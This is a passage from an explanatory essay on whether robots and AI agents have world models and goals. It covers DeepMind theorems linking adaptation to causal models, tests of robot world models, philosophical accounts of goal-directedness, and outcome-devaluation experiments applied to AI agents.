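Alternatively, people may have used a world model but learned about rewards faster than about connections. Nine short trips may have been too few to learn the new layout. Musial and colleagues think this less likely, partly because participants chose faster on average after the connections changed (529 milliseconds) than after a reward changed (576 milliseconds). Recomputing a route should have made them slower. But the researchers say their data aren't enough to decide between the explanations. Giallanza and colleagues propose instead that people in the picture experiment recalled similar individual experiences and their context. Their simulated memory system reproduced the main result without a separate successor representation.

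An artificial agent with a world model won't necessarily adapt either. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) describes a test for PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn to predict the effects of their actions from images. Each agent controls a simulated arm and earns a point for every moment the arm's tip is on a target. The reward then changes near only one of the two targets. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that the standard versions of PlaNet and Dreamer came close to the best possible score before the change but failed to adapt afterwards. The model-based robot at the junction can replace one entry and leave the rest alone, but a neural network uses the same weights for all its predictions. New training at one place can therefore disturb what the network has learned about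 others, and old training data can hinder the correction.

### Adapting to changed environments

These experiments compare particular learners. Two theorems from Google DeepMind concern whether any system that adapts well enough must have learned a model of the world, whatever its design.

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that has to do well after its environment changes. They describe the environment with a *causal model*, which specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities. The model therefore also predicts the effect of changing a variable.

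The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a score called its *utility*. Its *regret*, δ, is the average utility of the best possible policy minus that of its own policy. A *local intervention* changes one variable without regard to the others, for example by forcing a door shut. A *mixture* applies several interventions, each with a set probability.

Under the theorem, if the agent has low regret under every mixture of local interventions, its policies determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility. The model is exact when regret is zero. For small regret δ, the error in each probability grows in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing from the model. The result holds for almost all environments, except those where the probabilities cancel exactly.

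To prove this, Richens and Everitt imagine an oracle that returns the agent's policy for any mixture. They vary the mixture until the best decision changes, then calculate a probability from the point where it changes. Suppose a robot has to report whether a door is open and scores a point for each correct report. It can't see the door, which is open with probability *p*. Somebody then forces the door shut with probability *q*, and the robot is told *q*. The door is now open with probability (1 − *q*)*p*, so the robot should switch from "open" to "shut" when this falls below one half. If it switches at *q* = 0.375, then *p* = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Somebody then opens a window and repeats the test. If the robot switches at *q* = 0.167, then *p* has fallen to 0.6, so its choices reflect the window's influence on the door.

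Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. So for this class of problems, adapting to changes requires the same knowledge as having a causal model.

The theorem doesn't cover most of what robots do, because it assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables its utility depends on. Reporting whether a door is open satisfies this assumption, but opening the door doesn't. The theorem also assumes that the best decision depends on the environment, since an agent for which the same answer is always best needs no model. Finally, it covers only policies for known changes, so it doesn't apply to a robot that doesn't notice the barrier.

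### Achieving many different goals

The second theorem does cover agents that act on the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a probability *P* that never changes. The agent observes the state fully, has at least two actions and chooses between them without randomness.

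A goal in this theorem is a condition that the agent must bring about now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, such as fetching the mug, then opening the cabinet, then placing the mug. The *depth*, *n*, is the number of subgoals in the sequence. Goals can also be alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The agent's *failure rate*, δ, compares it with the best possible agent:

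probability that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × highest possible probability

If this holds for all goals up to depth *n*, where *n* is greater than 1, an algorithm can estimate every transition probability from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most:

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose pulling a drawer opens it with probability 0.8, and the robot's failure rate is 0.1. If the robot can handle goals of depth 11, the estimate of that probability is within 0.19 of the true value, and at depth 101 it is within 0.06. Raising the failure rate to 0.5 at depth 101 increases the error limit only to 0.08, so an agent that can pursue very long goals must have an accurate model even if it often fails. But the limit can be too loose for rare events. If a drawer jams once in a hundred pulls, the limit at depth 101 with a failure rate of 0.1 is 0.015, which is larger than the probability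 itself, so the robot could meet the condition without having learned that the drawer ever jams.

The proof infers probabilities from the robot's choices between two goals. Suppose the robot has to pull the drawer ten times, closing it after each success. It can satisfy its goal if the drawer opens at most *r* times or if it opens more than *r* times, but it has to commit to one of these, and its action shows which. If each pull has a 0.8 probability of opening the drawer, the drawer will probably open more than seven times, but probably not more than eight. A perfect robot will therefore choose "more than *r*" up to *r* = 7 and switch to "at most *r*" at *r* = 8. Anyone who sees the switch can infer that the probability is between about 0.74 and 0.84. More pulls narrow this range, while a less competent robot may switch at the wrong point, which widens it. The algorithm repeats this for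 every action and outcome.

Agents that pursue only immediate goals are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that a policy can be perfect at goals it must reach with its next action and still reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability. To open a drawer right now, a robot only needs to prefer pulling to pushing. It would make the same choice whether pulling worked 90% or 30% of the time.

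They also tested a version of the algorithm on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. So in practice, good average performance may be enough for the algorithm to work, at least in a small environment.

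Together, the theorems support the lesson of the corridors, that adapting to a new environment takes more knowledge than adapting to a new goal. Suppose a kitchen light is on whenever the fan is running. A robot that can predict both can plan for any goal in that kitchen without knowing whether the fan switches on the light or the light switches on the fan. But it does need to know which one controls the other if somebody disconnects the light. A shut door that the robot can see and has dealt with before is just another state of the same environment, so a model of that environment already covers it.

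### What the theorems don't establish about robots

Neither theorem shows that a robot has a world model just because it got round an obstacle. The 2025 theorem requires competence at a whole set of goals. If the set includes even one goal that the robot never achieves but could have, its failure rate is 1 and the error limit becomes infinite. Current robots fall well short of the required competence. VLAs usually failed to recover in LIBERO-Recover, and they often ignored an instruction that changed mid-movement. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee about what these robots have learned, though they could still have learned a good deal about the world and fail for other reasons, such as poor planning.

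*World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that a system in a large environment generally can't be competent at every goal. It proves that competence at some goals guarantees accurate predictions only for the transitions those goals involve. A robot that reliably puts mugs in cabinets may therefore have an accurate model of mugs and cabinets but not of drawers.

Robots also rarely see everything that matters, such as whether a door is locked. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to such cases and to agents that choose partly at random, though random choices make the estimate less accurate. It also points out that if every state looks the same to the agent, the best policy may not depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from it. According to the paper, the goals in the original proof test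 only whether an agent can judge which of two events is more likely when it moves at random, not whether it can move intelligently. Household benchmarks use a different kind of goal, such as putting a bowl on a plate, so they don't directly test the theorem's condition.

The algorithm shows that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a world model. Richens and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that the agent uses such a model to plan.

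### Robot world models that predict success for failed actions

Some robots have an explicit world model, a network that takes a proposed action and predicts the resulting images or how likely the task is to succeed. If the predictions are accurate, the robot can compare actions before trying them. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such networks can distinguish actions that work from actions that fail.

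One of them was Cosmos Policy, which outputs both movements and a predicted value between 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues altered successful movements in the LIBERO simulation, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early, and ran them to see which ones failed. They collected 484 failures on one group of tasks, and the network gave 79% of them a value above 0.5. Its average value was 0.601 for the failing actions and 0.603 for the successful ones, so its prediction hardly depended on the action. Yet the network completed 98.4% of these tasks when it controlled the robot. A robot can evidently do very well on familiar tasks even when its explicit predictions carry almost no information about what would happen if it acted differently.

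Ctrl-World, a network that predicts video, made similar errors when predicting how a physical arm would pick up and place a cup. In 65 of 71 failures, its predicted image was closer to a recording of success than to a recording of the failure. But this automatic measure counted more predictions as successes than people did. It classified 13 of a sample of 15 as successes, while three human judges classified eight.

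Xu and colleagues prove that ordinary training data can allow a network to ignore the action. If the data contains only one action for each situation, such a network can have the same training error as one that takes the action into account. Their argument has the same form as Li and colleagues' proof about ignored instructions.

Xu and colleagues' remedy, CureWM, supplies the missing comparisons between actions. It takes a successful demonstration, keeps the movement unchanged up to some point, and then alters it by different amounts. The robot executes each version, and the network trains on the recorded results, including altered movements that still succeeded. The share of the 484 failures with a value above 0.5 fell to 30% in the main training run and averaged 38% over four runs. In the main run, the average gap between successful and failing actions grew from almost nothing to 0.28.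 On the physical arm, the network made success-like predictions for 10 of 30 failing actions, compared with 27 of 30 for a network that had trained further on successes only.

Failures from the robot's own attempts were much less useful than altered demonstrations. With 140 failures of each kind, the robot's own failures produced a gap of 0.014, compared with 0.124 for the altered demonstrations. Training on the robot's own failures made the network predict worse outcomes for everything. These failures differed from the successes from the first movement on, so the network couldn't compare two actions from the same situation, though Xu and colleagues note that the two sets also differed in other ways.

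A network that gives lower values isn't necessarily better. On LIBERO's long tasks, Cosmos Policy gave only 2.5% of failing actions a value above 0.5, but it also gave almost every successful action a low value. CureWM changed little on those tasks, and on the original group of tasks it raised the share of successful actions with a low value from 31% to 38%. Most of the test failures also came from altering demonstrations that the network had already seen.

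Better predictions didn't make the robot better at its tasks. Average success across the four LIBERO groups was 96.6% with CureWM and 96.8% after the same amount of ordinary training. In another simulation, training on altered grasps made the predictions more sensitive to the action, but the robot opened a drawer in only 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28. Letting the robot choose the most promising of several actions didn't clearly help either. A world model helps a robot adapt only if the robot can also use the predictions to choose better actions.

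### A world model is not a goal

Even an accurate world model wouldn't show that a robot has a goal of its own. In the 2025 theorem, the researcher gives the agent one goal after another and reconstructs the model from its responses. Richens and colleagues describe this as the missing member of a set of three problems. Planning produces a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model, and their algorithm recovers the world model from a policy and a goal. Because the algorithm takes the goal as given, its result can't also be evidence for that goal.

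The same world model can serve opposite goals. A prediction that a mug will break if it falls is equally useful for protecting the mug and for breaking it. A network like Ctrl-World can predict the results of a robot's movements without choosing any of them. An agent with only immediate goals can choose perfectly without a model of how likely its actions are to work. Whether a robot's behaviour depends on the outcome it produces is a separate question. Experimenters can test this by making that outcome worthless.

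## Does getting round obstacles show that a system has goals?

A robot that puts down a mug to open a closed cabinet door, then picks the mug up again, seems to want the mug in the cabinet. A homing torpedo that turns whenever its target turns behaves similarly, yet few people would say it wants anything. Since the 1940s, engineers and philosophers have tried to work out what such systems have in common and whether that amounts to having a goal.

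### Purpose as feedback

The modern debate grew out of a wartime project that *The Birth of Cybernetics* describes. Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the current state and an intended one.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition. A clock runs in an orderly way but has no final condition to reach. A gun can be used for a purpose, but reaching a goal isn't part of how it works, since anyone can fire it at random. They call a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" because signals from the target guide its course. At each moment, the gap between the torpedo's present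 state and the goal, known as the error, controls what it does next. Engineers call this *negative feedback*.

Suppose a torpedo is pointing 10 degrees to the left of a ship and each turn corrects the error by a factor *k*:

new error = (1 − *k*) × old error

With *k* = 0.5, the error shrinks to 5 degrees, then 2.5, and the torpedo closes in. With *k* = 2.5, the torpedo swings 15 degrees too far to the right, then 22.5 degrees too far to the left, and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the same growing swings in a light-seeking machine and compare them to the movements of a patient with damage to the cerebellum, who spills a glass of water while lifting it to the mouth.

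Some purposeful movements get no feedback once they start. A snake may strike at a frog too quickly to react if the frog moves. A robot driven by a VLA is in a similar position while it executes an action chunk.

The philosophers Richard Braithwaite, Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel developed this into a general theory based on two patterns of behaviour. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines them roughly as follows:

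- *Plasticity*: the system reaches the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths.
- *Persistence*: if a disturbance within a certain range occurs, the system makes compensating changes that keep it on course for the outcome. An event counts as a disturbance only if it would otherwise have prevented the outcome.

The table applies both conditions to the torpedo, to a robot that can repair its plans, and to a marble in a bowl.

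| | Homing torpedo | Mug robot | Marble in a bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | It hits the ship | The mug is in the cabinet | It rests at the bottom |
| Plasticity | It can start anywhere within range of the ship's sound | It can use either cabinet door | It can start anywhere on the side of the bowl |
| Persistence | If the ship turns, it turns too | If the mug slips, it grasps again | If somebody pushes it up the side, it rolls back |
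| A limit | The ship is out of range | Both doors have jammed | Somebody lifts it out of the bowl |

This theory is attractive because it covers animals and machines, experimenters can test for both patterns, and it doesn't require the future to influence the present. But it also seems to imply that the marble has a goal.

### The marble in the bowl

Nagel didn't want to count marbles as goal-directed, because then almost any process that settles into an equilibrium would count too, and the term would no longer distinguish goal-directed systems from others. He therefore added the condition that the variables governing the system must be independent, meaning that at any moment the value of one is compatible with any value of the others.

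His example is the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. If an engineer disconnects the governor, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed, so the two depend on each other only because of how the engineer connected them. The mug robot also seems to pass, since the position of a mug and the movement of an arm are independent until software connects them. The marble is different because the laws of motion already fix how strongly it tends to roll back from any point on the side.

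It is less clear which variables have to be independent. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tests six versions of the condition and finds that each admits systems without goals or excludes systems with them.

| Version of the condition | Problem |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because temperature changes the band's length |
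| At least two independent forces restore the outcome | A steel pendulum above a magnet passes |
| The restoring forces are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles that regulate water in the blood fail, because each responds only to the blood |
| The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring forces | Most goal-directed systems fail, because they work by balancing one against the other |
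| The two are independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about | The marble passes, because shattering the bowl destroys the balance |
| The causal link between the two isn't simple and direct | A sufficiently elaborate pendulum passes |

Nagel's condition is therefore not sufficient for goal-directedness in any of these forms. Bedau's counterexamples assume that a pendulum has no goal however complicated it becomes. A defender of the theory could reject that assumption and accept that marbles and pendulums are goal-directed to a very small degree. But this has the awkward consequence that a broken thermostat that reliably holds a room at 30 degrees instead of 20 has 30 degrees as its goal, and so counts as working perfectly.

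The marble and the mug robot still behave differently. If the bowl has a ridge running round the inside, a marble released just above the ridge will stop behind it and won't climb over to reach the bottom. A robot that puts the mug down to open a door moves away from its goal for a while in order to reach it.

Taking a detour around an obstacle doesn't prove that a system planned its route. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes *Portia* spiders, which go round obstacles to reach their prey even when this means losing sight of it. The spiders scan the terrain first and seem to plan the route, but according to experiments cited in the paper, they choose each direction by a simple rule based on the horizontal lines they can see.

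### When the goal isn't there

Suppose a robot searches a house for a blue mug that isn't there. It looks in every room and goes round every obstacle, but it never reaches the outcome, so it fails the plasticity condition as stated. It also gets no feedback from the mug. Okasha gives the similar case of a salmon trying to return to a home stream that has dried up.

An obvious reply is that putting the mug away was the robot's goal if the robot would have found the mug and put it away had it been there. Tugby argues that this kind of reply faces many counterexamples. In one, a cat is waiting at a mousehole, but if a mouse appeared, the owner would immediately offer the cat some salmon. The cat wouldn't catch the mouse, although catching a mouse was its goal. Similarly, an owner might call the robot away as soon as it saw the mug.

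Adding "if nothing interferes" doesn't help much, because nobody can list everything that might interfere. If "interference" just means anything that prevents the outcome, the claim is only that the robot would have put the mug away unless something prevented it, which is also true of a stone.

Another reply is that the robot contains something that represents the missing mug. A planner can store the statement "the blue mug is in the cabinet" whether or not such a mug exists. Okasha considers this kind of representation the most promising basis for objective facts about goals. The system represents the goal, compares it with the current state, and acts to reduce the difference. The representation need not be conscious. But as Tugby points out, it's hard to see how very simple systems could literally have such representations. A torpedo that just steers towards the louder side may contain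 nothing that stands for a ship it has hit, so on this view it may not have a goal.

Tugby explores a different solution, in which goal-directedness is a real property that doesn't reduce to patterns of behaviour. On this view, the robot's directedness towards finding the mug explains why it would have found it, not the other way round. A system can therefore have a goal that it never reaches. However, the proposal alone doesn't give roboticists a way to find out which robots have the property.

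### Many goals for the same behaviour

The cat at the mousehole also illustrates a second problem, which Tugby takes from the philosopher Israel Scheffler. If no mouse appears, the cat's crouching fits waiting for a bird just as well as waiting for a mouse. Knowing that the cat would go after a mouse if one appeared doesn't show that it is waiting for a mouse, because it would also go after a bowl of cream.

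A robot carrying a mug towards a cabinet might be trying to store the mug, clear the counter or just move its gripper to the shelf. Experimenters can rule out some of these goals by taking the mug away. If the robot continues to the shelf with an empty gripper, it probably wasn't trying to store the mug. One robot in LIBERO-Recover did something similar after missing a bowl. Changing the instruction, as LIBERO-Plus did, can also show whether a robot is following its instruction or repeating a trained movement.

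Some possible goals are harder to tell apart because they usually occur together. Okasha discusses plankton that change their depth during the day. They respond mainly to light, but they probably benefit from something that goes with it, such as avoiding predators. An experimenter with a lamp can find out what the plankton respond to, but this doesn't determine whether their goal is a certain level of light or safety from predators.

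An internal representation of the goal further narrows what the robot could be trying to do. If the planner's goal is "the mug is in the cabinet", the robot isn't trying to clear the counter, even if it always clears the counter in the process. But the goal as stated may not specify whether any mug will do, or whether the mug has to stay there overnight. The planner's code may settle some of these details, and others may never have affected what the robot does.

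### Direction by a surrounding field

The biologist Daniel McShea explains goal-directed behavior by a system's surroundings. Duke University's *Teleology* sets out his proposal that every goal-directed system consists of something that moves within a larger *field* that directs it. For a homing torpedo, the field is the sound spreading out from the ship. The torpedo can start anywhere in that field, which gives it plasticity. If a current pushes it aside, the sound still directs it back, which gives it persistence. The torpedo also needs some freedom to wander, since without errors there would be nothing to correct.

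Some robot controllers fit this description well. SymSkill's skills steer the gripper towards its target from any position, so each position has its own direction of movement. The description may also apply to VLAs that ignore a new instruction, since they act as if the arm's position determined the task.

McShea extends the idea to human wants, which would act as fields within the brain. Someone who wants to post a letter may stop for a phone call, find the road closed and take another route, but the want keeps directing them to the post office. He acknowledges that this is speculation. It's also hard to say what counts as a field when there is no physical one, such as sound. A bowl and gravity direct a marble to the bottom from any point on the side, so the account needs some further reason to deny that the marble has a goal.

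### Value and self-maintenance

Bedau thinks the marble has no goal because its movement lacks value, since rolling to the bottom need not benefit anyone. But an animal could have a balance organ that works like a marble in a bowl, or a person could use a marble and a bowl to test whether a surface is stable. The marble would move exactly as before, but its movement would now contribute to a goal. Since the physics is the same, Bedau argues that physics alone can't determine whether a system is goal-directed.

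The benefit must go to something with interests of its own. Animals and plants can be better or worse off whatever anyone else thinks of them, but a whirlpool in a bath can't be, even though it needs a constant supply of water. A steam engine's governor benefits the people who use the engine. By the same reasoning, a robot that puts mugs away can be part of a goal-directed system because it benefits its owner, even if the robot has no interests of its own.

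This account has trouble with goals that benefit no one. A robot might work just as persistently to stack mugs in an empty house after its owner has moved away. Bedau says only that value is at least part of what equilibrium systems lack, and that the idea needs qualification. One possible qualification is that the behaviour need only be of a kind that usually benefits somebody.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, set a stricter standard. They start from the way living things maintain themselves. A heart that stops pumping has failed at something, because it and the other organs depend on each other. They argue that an animal's habits form a similar network, in which each habit can help or harm the others. The animal's goals matter because they help keep this network going. They also point out that tending towards a final state isn't enough for a system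 to have a goal, since by that standard the main goal of every living thing would be to die.

They also look at the whole course of an action. The goal must shape the behaviour from the start, and the system must be able to compensate for disturbances and switch to another strategy. When it succeeds, it should move on to something else. When it fails, it should respond in a way that depends on the goal. Robots in earlier sections meet parts of this standard:

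| Response to failure | Robot example |
|---|---|
| Blind repetition, which counts against having a goal | PLANEX orders the same action again when its effect never appears |
| Adjustment | SymSkill shifts the target of its grasp |
| A different strategy | Pigey switches to its other grasping tool |
| Giving up and moving to another goal | GRIM drops a search that has fallen too far behind |

Even a robot that did all of this wouldn't fully qualify. Barandiaran and Rama point out that a robot may halt at the end of a task just because its instructions have run out, and that it might record a failure that has no further consequences for it. They accept calling an artefact goal-directed when it follows a path towards an end its designer chose, but they don't consider it genuinely purposeful, because the goal doesn't come from a need to maintain itself.

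Their standard allows for absent goals, and they give the example of a bird that keeps migrating to a breeding ground where the climate no longer supports it. A critic could still ask why a system must maintain itself to have goals, since engineers can say quite precisely what a planner is trying to achieve even though its survival doesn't depend on the result.

### Having a goal as being predictable

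The philosopher Daniel Dennett avoids this dispute by denying that there is a sharp line between having a goal and behaving as if one had it. As Okasha explains, Dennett asks whether it's useful to treat a system as an agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the *intentional stance*.

Someone who assumes that the robot is trying to store the mug can predict that it will open a shut door, without knowing anything about its motors. The marble's movement is already easy to predict from gravity and the shape of the bowl, so assuming that it wants to reach the bottom doesn't help. The approach can therefore exclude marbles without any of Nagel's conditions. The approach also allows for degrees. Once a VLA has stopped responding to new instructions, the position of its arm is a better guide to what it will do than the goal a person has just given it.

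Some people will object that goals then depend on who is making the prediction. Okasha thinks Dennett may be right that there is no sharp line, but says there are still clear cases. Anyone who explains the *Portia* spider's detour as a plan has misunderstood it, because the simple rule explains it better.

### Can anyone measure it objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. One formal measure they criticise scores a system by how well its choices can be predicted by assuming that it is optimising some goal. Suppose a mouse is looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. No route is better than any other, so the measure gives every route a score of zero and can't distinguish searching from wandering. The same problem could arise with the robot looking for the missing mug.

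Their broader objection is that researchers must first decide how to describe the goal. A mouse that heads for cheese might be after this piece, any cheese, or anything that stops its hunger. Adding a detail to a goal produces a different goal that may fit the same behaviour equally well. The score also depends on how researchers model the situation, such as whether they include other agents that influence the mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system alone.

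They argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem, because different internal states can implement the same goal. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another network to identify the task from each one's weights. Neither a linear nor a non-linear version of that network did better than chance.

This experiment is weak evidence about robots. The small networks only sorted data points and didn't pursue anything over time. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the result might reflect the limits of the networks that read the weights, though both versions failed. And in some robots, engineers can easily find the goal by reading the planner's memory.

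Opponents also answer the broader objection by comparing the measure to a car's speed, which depends on whether it is measured relative to the road or to another car, but has a correct value once that is settled. Researchers could likewise state which goals they are comparing and which actions are available, and other groups could then check the result. This makes the measure objective in a limited sense, but it doesn't identify one description as the system's true goal.

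A robot may also be directed towards a goal but fail because it lacks the ability to reach it. Everitt and colleagues therefore first estimate what a system can do and then measure how much of that ability it uses. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such an approach could in principle handle some of their examples. They don't object to using these measures as practical tools if researchers are open about their assumptions.

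### Whose goal is it?

The accounts would differ in how they assess a robot whose designers supplied its goal, the alternatives it may choose if it fails, and the test for success. All the robots in earlier sections that replaced their own goals relied on their designers in this way to some extent.

| Account | What it implies about the robot |
|---|---|
| Persistence and plasticity | It is goal-directed within the range of disturbances it can handle, whoever designed it |
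| Inner representation | It has a goal if something inside it represents the outcome and guides its behaviour |
| McShea's fields | It is goal-directed if a larger structure keeps directing it back on course |
| Bedau's value account | It can be part of a goal-directed system that benefits its owner |
| Self-maintenance | It pursues an end that others have chosen and has no purpose of its own |
| Dennett's intentional stance | It has the goal to the extent that assuming so helps to predict it |

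Part of the disagreement disappears if we distinguish three claims: that the robot behaves as if it were pursuing a goal, that it represents the goal, and that the goal is its own.

Getting round obstacles is direct evidence only that a robot behaves as if it had a goal. The evidence is stronger if the robot copes with many different disturbances, so Pigey's recoveries from several kinds of interference are stronger evidence than a single detour would be. They don't show how it would handle disturbances unlike those tested.

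Whether the robot represents a goal depends on what happens inside it. The spider and the torpedo show that a system can get round obstacles or correct its course without representing the outcome, at least in any obvious way. A description of the goal inside the robot counts as representing the goal only if it affects what the robot does. When the instruction was switched late, for example, π0.5 received the new words but hardly acted on them. A planner that compares a stored goal with the current state and acts on the difference is a much clearer case of representing a goal.

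The claim that the goal is the robot's own is the hardest to assess. Whether somebody else supplied the goal doesn't settle the question, since a person who puts a mug away at a friend's request also got the goal from someone else. A machine may also do something its designer didn't intend. Tugby cites an example from Rosenblueth and Wiener of a weapon that persistently pursues victims its designer never meant it to kill. Its behaviour is directed towards something its designer didn't choose, but that alone doesn't give the weapon a stake in the result.

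Barandiaran and Rama hold that a system has goals only if failure matters to the system itself. Engineers could try to arrange this by cutting a robot's power whenever it dropped a mug. The robot would then have to avoid dropping mugs to keep running, but only because of a rule that the engineers had added and could remove. Barandiaran and Rama would probably still deny that the robot had goals, because its activities wouldn't sustain one another as an animal's do.

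## Which tests can tell pursuit of a goal from a trained routine?

A robot that puts down its mug and opens a shut cabinet may be pursuing the goal of getting the mug inside. It may instead have encountered so many shut doors in training that seeing one triggers a stored sequence of movements, or its arm may have caught the handle by luck. The mug ends up in the cabinet in all three cases, so a success rate can't distinguish them.

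Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, state the problem formally. Let M(π) be the score of a policy π, and let φ(π) be the property that researchers care about, such as the strategy the policy uses. If two policies A and B exist for which

M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B)

then the score does not identify the property. Researchers need a further test whose result differs whenever the property differs.

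Disturbing a robot isn't always enough to tell whether it is pursuing a goal or repeating a trained routine, because a system can withstand a disturbance without responding to it. Cherep and colleagues cite a comparison of trained policies for robot locomotion with a simple oscillator, which repeats a fixed rhythm without using sensors. The oscillator was competitive on the usual benchmarks, and it kept working when sensor noise made the trained policies much worse.

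### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists have a standard way of finding out whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome. In *outcome devaluation*, they make a trained outcome worthless and see whether the behaviour that earned it stops. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the usual procedure with rats:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
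2. Away from the lever, the experimenters give it pellets together with an injection that makes it ill, so it comes to dislike them. A control group gets the same pellets and injections on separate days.
3. The rat can press the lever again, but no pellets arrive.

If the rats that dislike the pellets now press less than the control group, they were pressing to get pellets. If they press just as much, psychologists call the pressing a *habit*, a response that a familiar situation triggers regardless of what the outcome is worth. The experimenters withhold pellets during the test because a rat that received one could learn then that pressing leads to something unpleasant. The same logic applies to removing the reward from the end of a corridor and watching the learner's first choice.

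Other laboratories use two levers with different rewards and let the rat eat its fill of one reward before the test. *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons* gives a formula for the result:

devaluation index = (*V* − *D*) / (*V* + *D*)

Here *V* is the number of presses for the reward that is still valuable and *D* is the number for the devalued one. A rat that presses 30 times for the valuable reward and 10 times for the devalued one has an index of 0.5, while a rat that presses 20 times for each has an index of 0.

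The same lever press can be goal-directed or habitual. As *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* recounts, Adams found that devaluing the reward reduced pressing after moderate training but not after extended training. The amount of practice isn't the only factor. Bouton and colleagues trained rats to press only while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewards, the rats still stopped pressing for devalued pellets, although about 360 rewards can create a habit when rats can press at any time. Further experiments suggested that this was because the rewards were less predictable. Rats formed a habit if they could earn a pellet during every tone, but not if they could earn one during only half of the tones. Moving a rat to a different setting or giving it unexpected rewards could also make a habit goal-directed again. The result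 of one test therefore applies only to behaviour after that kind of training and in that setting.

The test misleads if participants still value the outcome. In several experiments, people ate one snack until they were full, and most of them then kept pressing a key to earn more of it, even after only one day of training. Some researchers concluded that the task forms habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the snacks with money and made one outcome cost money instead of earning it. Most of their 107 participants then behaved in a goal-directed way, and habits were no more common after three days of training than after one. Apparent habits were more common among participants who had misunderstood the instructions about the change.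 Experimenters must therefore check that the outcome has lost its value for each participant.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, proposed a version of the test for AI agents. They want to know whether compulsive behaviour in people comes from poor knowledge of what each action earns or from habits that have grown too strong. Researchers would train two identical copies of an agent with rewards, one briefly and one at length. They would then set the reward for one outcome to zero in a separate phase, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless, and test it without feedback. If an agent keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the two explanations lead to different predictions:

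| Measurement | Poor knowledge of outcomes | Strong habit |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of training length | The agent persists after brief and long training | It persists only after long training |
| Knowledge of which response earns what | Impaired | Intact |
| Silencing the internal pathway from cue to response | It still persists | It stops |

Schulz and Scheuber rely mainly on the silencing step, because an agent can solve such a simple task in many ways. A language model's training text also includes descriptions of habits, so the model might just continue a pattern it has read about. As a control, an untrained copy would read a description of the training history. If that copy behaves the same way, experience may have had no effect beyond that of the description. Silencing avoids this problem because it changes the network and leaves the text alone. But it works only if researchers can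 separate the part of the network that carries habits from the part that evaluates outcomes, which may not be possible. The experiment is still a proposal.

### Changing what an action does

Experimenters can also leave the outcome's value alone and change how actions lead to it. AI has no standard definition of "agent" (Lassiter and Bent, 2026, *Defining AI Agents*), but *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases one on this kind of change. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water isn't an agent, because it wouldn't do anything different if the pipe were wider.

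In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse heads left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. Suppose someone changes the ice so that the mouse slides to the opposite side from the one it chose 75% of the time. Heading left now gives it a 0.70 chance, although the cheese hasn't moved. A mouse that is after the cheese and has learned about the ice will head left, while one with a fixed routine will keep heading right.

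To find out what the mouse wants, the experimenters can then hand out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. If it still adapts, the position itself mattered to it.

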